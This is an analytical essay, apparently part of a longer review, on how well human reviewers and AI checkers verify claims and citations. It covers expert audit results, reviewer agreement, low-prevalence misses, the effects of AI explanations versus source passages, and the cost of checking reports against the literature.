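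The paper also breaks down how experts responded to the agents. The breakdown seems to cover only the first audit round, since its shares add up to about 80 percent correct after the audit. The number of claims in each row below is calculated from the percentages.

| Expert at first | Agent | Expert after the audit | Share of test claims | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8 percent | 64 |
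| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4 percent | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6 percent | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3 percent | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8 percent | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2 percent | 16 |

When the agent was right and the expert was wrong, the expert switched to the correct verdict in 32 of 40 cases. When the agent was wrong and the expert was right, the expert kept the correct verdict in 19 of 23 cases and was misled in the other 4 (17 percent). Those 4 cases were only 2.8 percent of all test claims, but a less accurate agent would have had more chances to mislead experts.

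The agent alone was right about 104 of the 143 claims, or 73 percent. The experts scored 61 percent alone and 80 percent after seeing the agent's evidence.

In this round, the experts never corrected a claim that both they and the agent had initially judged wrongly. The procedure almost guarantees this, because if there are only two possible verdicts, an expert and an agent who are both wrong agree, and the claim isn't sent back for review. Later agents exposed some of these mistakes. There were 16 such claims after the first audit round but only 13 wrong verdicts of any kind at the end, so at least three of the 16 were corrected. An error that every agent shares with the expert would remain after all the rounds.

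### What else could explain the improvement?

Huang and colleagues describe no control group that rechecked the claims without AI. The experts saw the same claims repeatedly, and a tired reader may miss errors the first time but catch them on a second look. The experts also learned from disagreements which claims to recheck, which could have helped even if they had ignored the agent's explanation.

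Another problem is that most of the test claims contained errors, so an expert who simply became more suspicious would have scored higher. Suppose an expert chose "unsupported" whenever they and the agent disagreed. On a planted error, that expert would switch when the agent correctly rejected the claim and keep their verdict when the agent wrongly accepted it, and both would look like good judgment in the table above. The expert would be wrong only on supported claims, and the 12 disagreements that ended in a wrong verdict could all have come from the 23 supported test claims. The published totals can't rule this out, but separate scores for supported and unsupported claims could.

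Suspicion probably doesn't explain everything, because the experts also had to weigh evidence and, from the second audit round, write down their reasons for changing a label. The improvement from 61 to 91 percent still most likely reflects the combined effect of AI evidence, repeated checking and a hint about where to look. To separate these effects, one group of experts could recheck the claims with no help, and another could recheck them knowing only which ones someone had disputed.

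### Do reviewers agree with each other?

In most studies nobody knows the right answers beforehand, so researchers report how often two reviewers agree. The usual measure is kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If p is the share of items on which the reviewers agree, and e is the share on which they would agree if each handed out the same number of flags at random, then

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e).

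Suppose two reviewers each check the same 100 citations, and each flags 17.

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 13 | 4 |
| First reviewer accepts | 4 | 79 |

The two checkers agree on 92 of the 100 citations. If each flagged 17 percent of them at random, they would be expected to agree on 0.17² + 0.83², or 71.8 percent. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.92 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718), or about 0.72.

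Baethge and Jergas reviewed 46 studies that compared medical publications with their sources. Only 7 reported kappa, which measures agreement between checkers after correcting for chance. The mean was 0.73, with a range from 0.61 to 0.96. Checkers may agree more about major errors than minor ones.

Reviewers can disagree more than a kappa of this size suggests. In the example, the two reviewers flagged 21 citations between them and disagreed about 8 of those. Both would report that 17 percent of the citations were wrong, but they would give an author considerably different lists of citations to correct.

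Like automatic checkers, two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. If they make all the same mistakes, their kappa is 1, no matter how many errors they miss. In a pilot for the DeepFact study, second reviewers whose specialty differed even slightly from the topic often deferred to the first reviewer, which raised agreement without necessarily making the verdicts more accurate.

Consistency over time doesn't show that judgments are correct either. About a month after the final round, the DeepFact experts judged the ordinary claims again, with all the agents' verdicts in view, and gave the same answer 92.7 percent of the time.

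Baethge and Jergas acknowledge that there is no gold standard for judging whether a citation is accurate. If the reviewers in their studies missed errors as often as the DeepFact experts did, human authors' citation error rate is higher than the estimated 16.9 percent.

### Do readers open the sources?

Readers who never open a source can't notice that it fails to support the claim. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) observed 12 undergraduates using nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They asked the students to study each answer and judge its accuracy, without mentioning the references. The students' rates of hovering over and clicking on references were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22 percent and 12 percent respectively. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for some systems with less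 accurate references.

The paper does not make clear whether these rates are shares of the references shown. If they are, a click rate of 12 percent on ChatGPT's average of 9.5 references is about one click per answer. That is some checking, though not much for people told to judge accuracy. The sample was also very small, and cursor activity does not show what someone read.

People check less when nobody has asked them to. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyzed the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults. When Google showed an AI summary above its search results, users clicked a link inside the summary in only 1 percent of visits. According to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*, Google called the methodology flawed and said that the searches did not represent its traffic. The conclusion would change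 only if the true figure were much higher. But many searches concern trivial matters that nobody needs to verify, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people check a claim before relying on it.

Professionals with a duty to check citations also sometimes fail to do so. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI output, describes a court filing that cited nonexistent cases. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court noticed, and the court relied on the cases in an order that an appeals court later vacated. Reviewers at leading conferences have also let fabricated references through. Searching for the title usually exposes an entirely made-up reference, so the most likely explanation is that nobody looked these up.

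When people don't check, effort is part of the reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and also when they had a more favorable view of AI. Checking a citation takes extra work too, since the reader has to open the page and find the relevant passage.

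### How long does a verdict take?

For *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to check an article about the film industry against a table of 1,724 films. Participants could use an automatic checker, a chatbot, a searchable version of the table and a tool for drawing charts. They chose which claims to check and talked through their reasoning as they worked. Sessions averaged 24.3 minutes and 6.0 verdicts, or about four minutes per verdict.

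Participants also spent an average of 33.6 seconds on each verdict, according to the paper. Six verdicts at that speed would take less than three and a half minutes, so this figure probably covers only the last step, after the investigation. The four-minute average covers too much, because it includes reading the article, choosing claims and explaining each step aloud.

Even with this much time and help, participants missed many errors. The researchers had written six of the article's claims themselves, so they knew which were true and which were misleading. In the cases where a participant had also run the automatic checker, participants caught misleading claims 15 times out of 29 (52 percent) and correctly accepted true ones 42 times out of 45, a false alarm rate of 7 percent. The checker caught the misleading claim in 12 of the same 29 cases.

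Most of the mistakes came from a single claim, that dramas had the highest average rating and therefore audiences everywhere prefer serious storytelling. The table confirms the rating but cannot establish what audiences everywhere prefer. Participants' confidence still averaged 6.6 out of 7 when they judged a claim true, and that was their verdict on most of the misleading claims they missed.

Checking research reports takes much longer. Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 hours of expert work for 944 claims, including 323 that they checked in-house, or at least 25 minutes per claim over all the rounds. Participants in the film study were given the only source they needed, while the DeepFact experts had to search the scientific literature. Comparing one claim with one cited article probably takes an amount of time between the two, depending on how long and technical the article is.

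### Do people miss more errors when errors are rare?

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the trials contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as do drivers looking for road hazards.

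People might miss rare targets because they become worse at recognizing them, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Psychologists separate the two with a pair of measures based on the hit rate h and the false alarm rate f:

sensitivity: d′ = z(h) − z(f)

criterion: c = −(z(h) + z(f)) / 2

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Higher sensitivity means that a person is better at telling targets from everything else. A higher criterion means that the person is more reluctant to report a target.

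| Invented reviewer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects many errors | 93 percent | 10 percent | 2.8 | −0.1 |
| Expects few errors | 70 percent | 1.3 percent | 2.8 | 0.9 |

These two reviewers are equally good at recognizing errors, but the second misses more than four times as many.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report them, by 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity (the ability to tell targets from non-targets) did not clearly change. Professionals showed about the same shift as novices. The true effect may be smaller, because the smallest studies tended to find the largest shifts, a possible sign that studies with weak results went unpublished. More than half of the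 eligible comparisons also lacked the data needed for the analysis.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10 or 50 percent of trials and instead attribute most of the misses to lapses of attention. Huang and colleagues saw something similar in their pilot, where reviewers concentrated well on the first few claims of a report and did worse as they went on.

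None of these experiments had people compare claims with sources, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to citation checking. The shift was larger when people were told after every trial whether they were right, and reviewers of documents seldom get that feedback. In a face-matching task, people missed more of the rare mismatches only when they received feedback. Caruso and colleagues note that in some sorting tasks without feedback, the effect reverses, and people stretch a category to include more items as true examples become rarer. Deciding whether a source supports a claim is more like matching or sorting than searching a picture, so a reviewer of a very accurate report might miss more of its few errors, or might start flagging trivial differences in wording.

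If reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare, the DeepFact result may overstate how well people check careful writing. About 27 percent of the ordinary claims in that test were unsupported, and the planted errors raised the share to about 40 percent, far higher than in a good report. The experts also knew they were being tested.

The effect is also hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting short bursts of trials with many targets and immediate feedback helped, and this also increased false alarms. The nearest equivalent in citation checking would be to occasionally interrupt reviewers with a short batch of claims containing many planted errors and show them the answers immediately.

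## Does AI help make reviewers better or only faster?

AI help usually makes reviewers faster, but whether they also catch more errors depends on what the AI shows them. In most experiments, people who were shown passages from the source stayed as accurate or became slightly more accurate. Explanations that argued for an answer led people to accept more wrong answers. Experts working in their own fields benefited more from AI help, probably for several reasons.

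### Three kinds of help

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, asked 162 members of the US public to check answers that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each article had five answers, which covered details such as the study's location, main finding and recommended actions. On average, 30 percent of the answers each person saw were wrong. The researchers had asked a language model to write these plausible but incorrect answers. One placed a Scottish study of the capercaillie, a large grouse, in Alberta.

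Each participant had one kind of help. The first group could open the full article. The second saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer. The third saw an explanation written by a language model. The instructions described this model as a different AI that would check the answer.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
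| Accuracy | 85.7 percent | 83.1 percent | 80.8 percent |
| Answers accepted | 71.5 percent | 64.7 percent | 86.5 percent |
| Hit rate on wrong answers (calculated) | 74 percent | 81 percent | 40 percent |
| False alarm rate on right answers (calculated) | 9 percent | 16 percent | 2 percent |

The explanations saved almost half the time, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. But by the calculated hit rates, people with explanations caught only about 40 percent of the wrong answers, roughly half as many as people with passages.

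The hit rates follow from the published averages. A judgment is correct if the participant rejects a wrong answer or accepts a right one. With hit rate h and false alarm rate f,

accuracy = 0.3h + 0.7(1 − f)

acceptance = 0.3(1 − h) + 0.7(1 − f).

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes f and gives

h = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6.

For the explanation group, this is 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865) / 0.6, or about 0.40.

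The paper's own tests on the wrong answers agree with these estimates. The explanation group did significantly worse than both other groups, by 1.18 standard deviations against the full article and 1.78 against the passages. The estimated gaps are 33 and 40 percentage points. The two sets of figures are consistent if individual hit rates within a group had a standard deviation of 20 to 30 points, which is plausible when each person saw only four or five wrong answers.

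### Why accuracy hides the missed errors

Suppose each group checked 100 answers, 30 of them wrong. The group with the full article would miss 8 wrong answers and reject 6 right ones, for a total of 14 mistakes. The explanation group would miss 18 wrong answers and reject 1 right one, for a total of 19. The explanation group would miss ten more wrong answers, but its total would be only five higher because it would reject five fewer right ones.

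If only 5 percent of answers were wrong and both rates stayed the same, the explanation group would even appear better than the group with the full article. It would judge about 95 percent of answers correctly, compared with 90 percent, but would still miss 60 percent of the errors.

The explanations seem to have changed people's willingness to reject an answer much more than their ability to recognize a wrong one. Sensitivity, calculated from the rates in the table, is about 2.0 for the full article, 1.9 for the passages and 1.8 for the explanations. The criterion, which measures reluctance to report an error, is 0.3, 0.1 and 1.2, respectively. These figures are rough because they come from group averages, but the shift in the criterion is too large to come from rounding.

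The time saved also looks different when divided by the number of errors caught. Both the full article and the explanations required about three and a half minutes of checking per caught error, compared with a little over two minutes for the passages. (The published times cover only correct judgments, so this is another approximation.)

Participants had little sense of the difference, with average confidence between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5 in all three groups. The explanation group trusted its supporting material no more than the other groups trusted theirs, but it trusted the AI that produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups.

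The experiment was a severe test of explanations because the prompt told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. The model sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway, and the researchers kept those objections, so some of the errors that participants caught may be ones the explanation had pointed out. With neutral instructions, the model would probably have objected more often, and the hit rate might have been much higher. The participants also had no personal stake in the data, unlike a researcher who plans to use it.

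For simple answers, such as a location, the kind of help made no significant difference to accuracy. For answers that combined information from several parts of the article, such as a list of threats or the main finding, people given the full article were significantly more accurate than people given explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people given passages, though that difference could be due to chance. The passages group accepted fewer of these answers than the full-article group, perhaps because three paragraphs often lacked part of the evidence and people rejected what they could not confirm. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests the good result for passages may not carry over to research reports, where many claims combine several findings.

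### Explanations compared with passages

An earlier experiment found the same weakness in AI explanations that were meant to be accurate. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people judged claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Half of the claims were true. For each claim, ChatGPT read ten passages from Wikipedia, judged whether the claim was true and explained why. Its verdicts were right 78 percent of the time.

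| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61 percent | 49 percent |
| Ten passages | 79 percent | 54 percent |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87 percent | 35 percent |
| Explanations for and against | 73 percent | 56 percent |
| Passages and explanation | 87 percent | 43 percent |

People had almost the same overall accuracy with ChatGPT's explanations (74 percent) as with passages (73 percent), but they took 1.0 minute per claim with explanations and 2.5 minutes with passages. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Reading both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim and did not clearly improve on passages alone. Showing people explanations for and against a claim reduced the damage when ChatGPT was wrong, but also removed much of the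 benefit when it was right.

The tie between explanations and passages depends on how often the AI is right. If q is that share, and the accuracies in the table stay the same, explanations give the better average when

0.87q + 0.35(1 − q) > 0.79q + 0.54(1 − q),

which is true when q is above about 0.70. With an AI that was right 95 percent of the time, people would score about 84 percent with explanations and 78 percent with passages. But someone who simply copied the AI's verdict would score 95 percent. A human reviewer of a very accurate AI is useful mainly for the few cases it gets wrong, and explanations did the most harm in exactly those cases.

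Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, studied these cases more directly in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They built an AI fact-checker and tested it on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. It judged 87.7 percent of them correctly, compared with 75.1 percent for individual human raters. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it judged only 60.5 percent correctly, and people did better.

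For these difficult sentences, the researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help. Only one raised average accuracy significantly, from 69.3 to 73.3 percent. It showed people the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. This evidence helped when the AI's hidden verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. When people also saw the reasoning and verdict, their accuracy was about 86 percent if the AI was right but significantly lower than that of unaided people if it was wrong.

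Jain and colleagues then combined the two, using the AI's verdict where it was confident and giving the other sentences to several people who saw the evidence. This combination judged 91.3 percent of all the sentences correctly, compared with 89.3 percent when the people had no help. Part of the gain may come from practice, because the people with evidence worked later and some had done the task before. In a later round with more experienced raters, the combination reached 90.3 percent when the raters had no help. Showing them evidence gave no significant benefit in that round, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were alone.

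### Research that increases confidence in wrong answers

Perhaps people accept wrong explanations because they spend only a minute or so on each claim. The second study in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gave people much longer. In it, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They first estimated the probability that each of two possible answers was correct, then read a long answer by GPT-4 and estimated again. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always; its actual accuracy was 75 percent. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate.

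Half of the participants also had a list of research questions from GPT-4 to help them test its answer, such as what a particular Lojban word means. The list did not improve final accuracy, which was 73 percent with it and 74 percent without it. On average, neither group did better than someone who always accepted GPT-4's answer. The quality of the list may have been part of the problem, since experts thought only about 40 percent of its questions were likely to help a non-expert.

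When GPT-4's answer was wrong, participants were on average more confident in it after their research than before, whether or not they had the list. Their confidence rose more when GPT-4 was right, so the research helped them somewhat in telling right answers from wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. People may have become more confident each time they confirmed a true statement in a long answer, even when its conclusion was false. The same could happen with research reports, where a reader can confirm several dates and names without testing the main claim. Another possible cause is that the questions were specialized, and the web pages a non-expert finds may point to the same wrong answer that GPT-4 gave.

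Ten other people did the same research without seeing an AI answer, and they also averaged 73 percent. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 points in the groups that saw GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two scored below 60 percent. These results hint that seeing the AI's answer pulled both good and bad researchers towards the AI's own accuracy, but ten people are too few to be sure.

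### Evidence within easy reach

Passages can help only people who read them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) placed two pieces of evidence behind buttons on the same screen as an AI system's verdict. The 208 participants each judged eight claims and chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Sixty-four percent opened both pieces for every claim, and only three people never opened any. This is far more checking than in studies of links to outside pages, but these participants were in an experiment about judging claims, and the evidence was one click away.

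The AI was wrong about half of the claims. Participants used its verdict 73 percent of the time when it was right and 36 percent when it was wrong. One group saw explanations of the verdict, another saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they used wrong verdicts.

This seems to conflict with the CSIRO result, but participants in the CSIRO explanation group had no access to the article or its passages. Easy access to the evidence may have protected people from misleading explanations, though the experiment can't confirm this because every group had the evidence. The explanations reduced how much people read. Without one, 83 percent opened every piece of evidence, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the groups with explanations. Choosing more research is easier than identifying an error, so the low use of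 wrong verdicts probably overstates how many errors people would have caught.

Another approach is to label answers with a confidence level or a list of sources. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults one screenshot each of a chatbot's answer about plant care, physics or medicine. Some answers had no label. Others had source icons, a percentage, or the words "high confidence" or "low confidence". The researchers assigned high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so the confidence level was unrelated to whether the answer was correct.

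People responded to the chatbot's stated confidence even though it didn't reflect the chatbot's real accuracy. On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about as much (3.77 and 3.62), although one wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day. The effects of the confidence labels were small, and differences between types of label disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. A confidence level that reflected real accuracy might help, but people would have to understand it. In interviews with eight users, some took a percentage to mean the probability that the answer was correct, others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate, and one thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer.

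In the same paper's survey of 1,000 AI users, about 95 percent said they verified answers at least sometimes but not always, and only 14 people said they always did. These are self-reports, and the low click rates in browsing studies suggest that "sometimes" may mean rarely.

### Why did the experts improve?

These results are much less encouraging than those of the DeepFact study, where experts' accuracy on test claims rose from 61 to 91 percent over several rounds of reviewing an AI checker's objections. A more accurate AI does not explain the difference. In the first round, the checker judged 73 percent of the test claims correctly, close to the 75 percent for GPT-4 in Recchia and colleagues' study and the 78 percent for ChatGPT in Si and colleagues' study.

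Expertise is a more likely reason. The DeepFact experts knew the literature and could recognize a weak argument. When they were right and the checker was wrong, they usually kept their verdict. The people who researched law and Lojban had little basis for questioning GPT-4's answer, since their first guesses were only slightly better than chance. Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed data from a more optimistic 2022 study and concluded that its participants had probably done well partly by relying on their own knowledge when they had it and on the AI when they didn't. This strategy becomes less useful as AI systems learn more of what their reviewers know.

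Financial incentives probably matter less. The DeepFact experts had to pass hidden tests to receive full payment. But 39 of the freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer, and they too became more confident in wrong answers. People can work harder for money and still not know which evidence is misleading.

The studies also used AI for different purposes. In the CSIRO experiment, the AI mostly defended the answer under review. Huang and colleagues used the checker to challenge verdicts that experts had already given, which gave the experts a reason to recheck claims they had accepted too quickly.

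Asking for a decision may also have mattered. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed the outputs of an AI judge of teaching videos. They could apparently tell planted errors from correct outputs, since they agreed less with the errors, but they changed their own ratings in only 21 percent of cases with planted errors and 17 percent of cases with correct outputs.

Finally, the mix of right and wrong claims favored the DeepFact experts. Most of their test claims contained an error, so becoming more suspicious would have raised their score. In the CSIRO experiment, 70 percent of the answers were right, so help that made people more trusting reduced their accuracy only a little. If most of the DeepFact claims had been right and most of the CSIRO answers wrong, the experts' gain would probably have been smaller, and the harm from explanations would have been obvious from accuracy alone.

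These results suggest that reviewers should see the relevant passages first, give a verdict, and only then see an AI checker's objections. That order is a reasonable guess based on separate experiments, none of which compared an AI that defends a claim with one that challenges it, using the same reviewers and the same cited sources.

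## Does checking cost more than writing, and does the gap widen?

Using a program to compare a claim with its cited source can cost less than writing the claim did. Searching the wider literature to check whether the claim is true can cost more than a hundred times as much as writing it, and having experts do this costs about ten times more again. Whether the gap is widening depends on how the cost of checking grows with document length and how it changes as models improve, which these ratios don't measure.

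### The cost of checking one report

DeepFact-Eval, the agent Huang and colleagues built to check claims against the literature, costs $1.16 per claim when run on GPT-4.1 at December 2025 prices. Most of that cost comes from reading. For each claim, the agent reads the equivalent of 517,000 tokens, roughly the length of four novels, and writes fewer than 19,000.

To save money, the agent can check several related claims together and search for their shared evidence only once.

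| Claims checked together | Cost per claim | Cost of 300 claims | Accuracy | Hit rate (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.16 | $348 | 83.4 percent | about 77 percent |
| 5 | $0.30 | $90 | 77.9 percent | about 63 percent |
| 10 | $0.21 | $63 | 76.3 percent | about 58 percent |

Accuracy falls by 7 points from the top row to the bottom, but the hit rate falls by almost 20. The false alarm rate stays at 11 to 12 percent, so accuracy falls because the agent accepts more unsupported claims. Suppose 30 of the 300 claims are unsupported and the hit rates are the same as in the table. Checking the claims in groups of ten would catch about 17 of the unsupported ones for $63, and checking each claim separately would catch about 23 for $348. Catching the six extra errors would cost nearly $50 each.

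Writing a report is much cheaper. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, recorded what 16 agents spent on model calls. The average cost per report was $2.13 for OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, $0.56 for Perplexity's agent, and about one cent for an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The OpenAI figure may be out of date, since OpenAI's documentation, according to *Idea2Prior* (2026), gave July 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for two of its Deep Research models. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), four agents each wrote 360 memos of 900 to 1,200 words for an estimated total of $955, or about 66 cents per memo. They used most of their tokens for reading, with about 230 input tokens for every output token.

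Using DeepFact-Eval to check a 300-claim report from o3 Deep Research costs 30 to 160 times as much as writing the report. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that misleading articles cost 3 to 169 times as much to check with an agent as to generate.

The result is different when a program only has to compare each claim with its cited source. At the prices for DEER, the benchmark by Han and colleagues, checking 300 claims this way costs about $1, and less than a third of that in the cheaper mode. It costs less mainly because the citation supplies the evidence, so DEER's judge doesn't have to search for it. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026), a mathematical study of limited attention, points out that a search can easily find many plausible sources, but a system can read and cross-check only a few of them. The cheaper check can't replace one that searches for evidence, because it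 tests whether the cited source supports the claim, not whether the claim is true.

Experts cost more than either program. Huang and colleagues paid outside experts about $30 an hour, and the work took about 25 minutes per claim across all rounds.

| Task | Cost for a report with 300 claims |
|---|---|
| Comparing claims with their cited sources (DEER) | $0.29 to $1.04 |
| Writing the report (o3 Deep Research) | $2.13 |
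| Checking against the literature in groups of ten (DeepFact-Eval) | $63 |
| Checking against the literature one claim at a time (DeepFact-Eval) | $348 |
| Checking by experts, all rounds | about $3,800 |

The last figure assumes $30 for every hour, including the researchers' time. The first round took about two thirds of the experts' time, so a single pass might cost about $2,500. However, the experts were only 61 percent accurate at that stage. Senior specialists would charge more than these PhD students.

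The table leaves out the time people spend reviewing the claims a program flags. In the earlier example of a good report, only about five of the checker's 49 flags were correct. Running the program might cost a dollar, but at four minutes per flag, roughly the pace in the film study, a reader would need more than three hours to go through the flags and find those five errors.

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about code review at OpenAI, Trębacz (2025) says a review comment is worth making only if the expected damage it prevents outweighs the effort of verifying it plus the expected damage from a wrong comment. Trębacz describes initially dismissing a comment from the AI reviewer and needing an hour to discover that it was right.

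An author writes a document once, but many people may check it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that each reader, reviewer or AI system verifying a scientific paper has to reconstruct its argument. If 50 readers each spend half an hour checking the same report, they spend 25 hours in total, probably much of it on the same few claims.

### Longer documents

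When each claim has its own source, a report with twice as many claims takes twice as much work to check. The work per claim can fall when several claims share a source, because the checker reads the source only once.

DeepFact-Eval's prices give an idea of how much this saves. Suppose that every group of claims has a shared cost s, mostly for finding and reading documents, and that each claim adds a cost a of its own. In a group of g claims, the cost per claim is then

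a + s/g.

The prices for one claim and for groups of five give s = $1.08 and a = $0.09, rounded to the nearest cent. For groups of ten, the formula predicts $0.19 per claim, close to the actual $0.21. By this rough model, more than 90 percent of the cost of checking a single claim goes to work that other claims could share, but even very large groups would not bring the price below about 9 cents per claim.

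Some costs grow faster than the document. DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report for each claim to work out what the claim means. Doubling the report's length doubles both the number of claims and the text to read for each one, so this part of the cost quadruples. This cost is small at ordinary lengths. If a report with 300 claims is 15,000 tokens long, reading it 300 times takes 4.5 million tokens, or about $9 of the $348 total. In a report ten times as long, the rereading would cost about $900 of roughly $4,300.

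Checking whether a report contradicts itself can be a bigger problem. Each of n claims could conflict with any of the others, which gives

n(n − 1)/2

pairs to compare.

| Claims | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 10 | 45 |
| 100 | 4,950 |
| 300 | 44,850 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 |

At a tenth of a cent per comparison, checking every pair of claims would cost about $45 for a report with 300 claims and $500 for one with 1,000. Some contradictions appear only when three claims are read together. For example, a report might say that a trial had 200 nurses, that 120 of them napped and that 100 did not. Any two of these figures are compatible, but the three cannot all be right. A report with 300 claims has almost 4.5 million possible sets of three.

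Not every pair of claims has to be compared, because most pairs are unrelated. If a program first sorts 300 claims by subject into 30 groups of ten, only 1,350 pairs remain. If the groups stay the same size as the report grows, the number of pairs, and so the work of comparing them, grows in proportion to the number of claims. However, the program misses contradictions between claims in different groups, such as a figure in the introduction that conflicts with one in an appendix.

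Theoretical work often simply assumes a growth rate. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, study AI systems that generate possible discoveries, such as proofs or molecules, and keep those that pass a check. They suggest the formula

cost of checking = τ₀ × ℓ^β, with β ≥ 1,

where ℓ is the length of the candidate and τ₀ a base cost. Doubling the length doubles the cost if β is 1 and quadruples it if β is 2. The formula is an illustration, and they did not estimate β from data. For citations, comparing each claim with its own source corresponds to a β of 1, and comparing every pair of claims to a β of about 2.

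Their model also shows why cheaper writing stops helping once checking is the main expense. With a budget B, a generation cost of c and a checking cost of τ per document, the number of documents someone can both write and check is

B / (c + τ).

If each report costs $2 to write and $63 to check, $6,500 covers 100 reports. If writing became free, the same budget would cover 103.

Many reviewers have the same amount of time however long the document is. Someone with time for 20 claims can check a fifth of a report with 100 claims, but only a fifteenth of one with 300. Bańka and Chudziak (2026) calculate in *More Claims, Less Evidence* that, in such cases, a pass is weaker evidence about the whole document when the document is longer. Checking a sample of claims takes little time, but someone who wants the same confidence in a longer document may have to check more of them.

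### How long it takes to catch one error

Better models make fewer errors, so a reviewer has to check more claims to find each one. If a reviewer checks N claims at t seconds each, the work takes Nt seconds. If a share b of the claims is unsupported and the reviewer's hit rate is h, the reviewer catches N × b × h errors. Dividing the first by the second gives

time per error caught = t / (b × h).

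The first row below shows the result of the CSIRO experiment in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), in which 30 percent of answers were wrong. The other rows estimate the result at lower error rates, assuming that the time per answer and the hit rates stay the same.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
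| 30 percent | 3.5 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 10 percent | 10 minutes | 7 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 percent | 1.7 hours | 1.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 0.1 percent | 17 hours | 11 hours | 17 hours |

In this table, checking 300 answers against the full article takes about 3.8 hours, whether 90 of them are wrong or only three. The reviewer catches about 66 errors and misses 24 when 90 answers are wrong, and catches about two and misses one when three are wrong. The document with fewer errors is much safer to rely on, even though each error caught takes 30 times as much checking time.

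The rising cost affects whether checking everything is worthwhile. At $30 an hour, catching an error with the full article costs about $1.70 when 30 percent of answers are wrong and about $52 when 1 percent are. Catching a wrong drug dose is easily worth $52, but few people would pay that to correct a film's release date.

The figures in the table are probably too low for research reports, because the answers came from short news articles. At 25 minutes per claim, as in the DeepFact study, a reviewer with a hit rate of 74 percent would need about 56 hours to catch one error if 1 percent of claims were wrong. The hit rate may also fall as errors become rarer or subtler, and halving it would double the time per error caught.

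The problem is different for an AI system that searches for new discoveries, because there the valid results are rare. In the NOVA model, let M be the share of candidates that are new and valid, U the share that are invalid, r the share of new valid candidates that the check accepts, and δ the share of invalid candidates that it accepts by mistake. Of the new results it accepts, the share that are invalid is approximately

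δU / (rM + δU).

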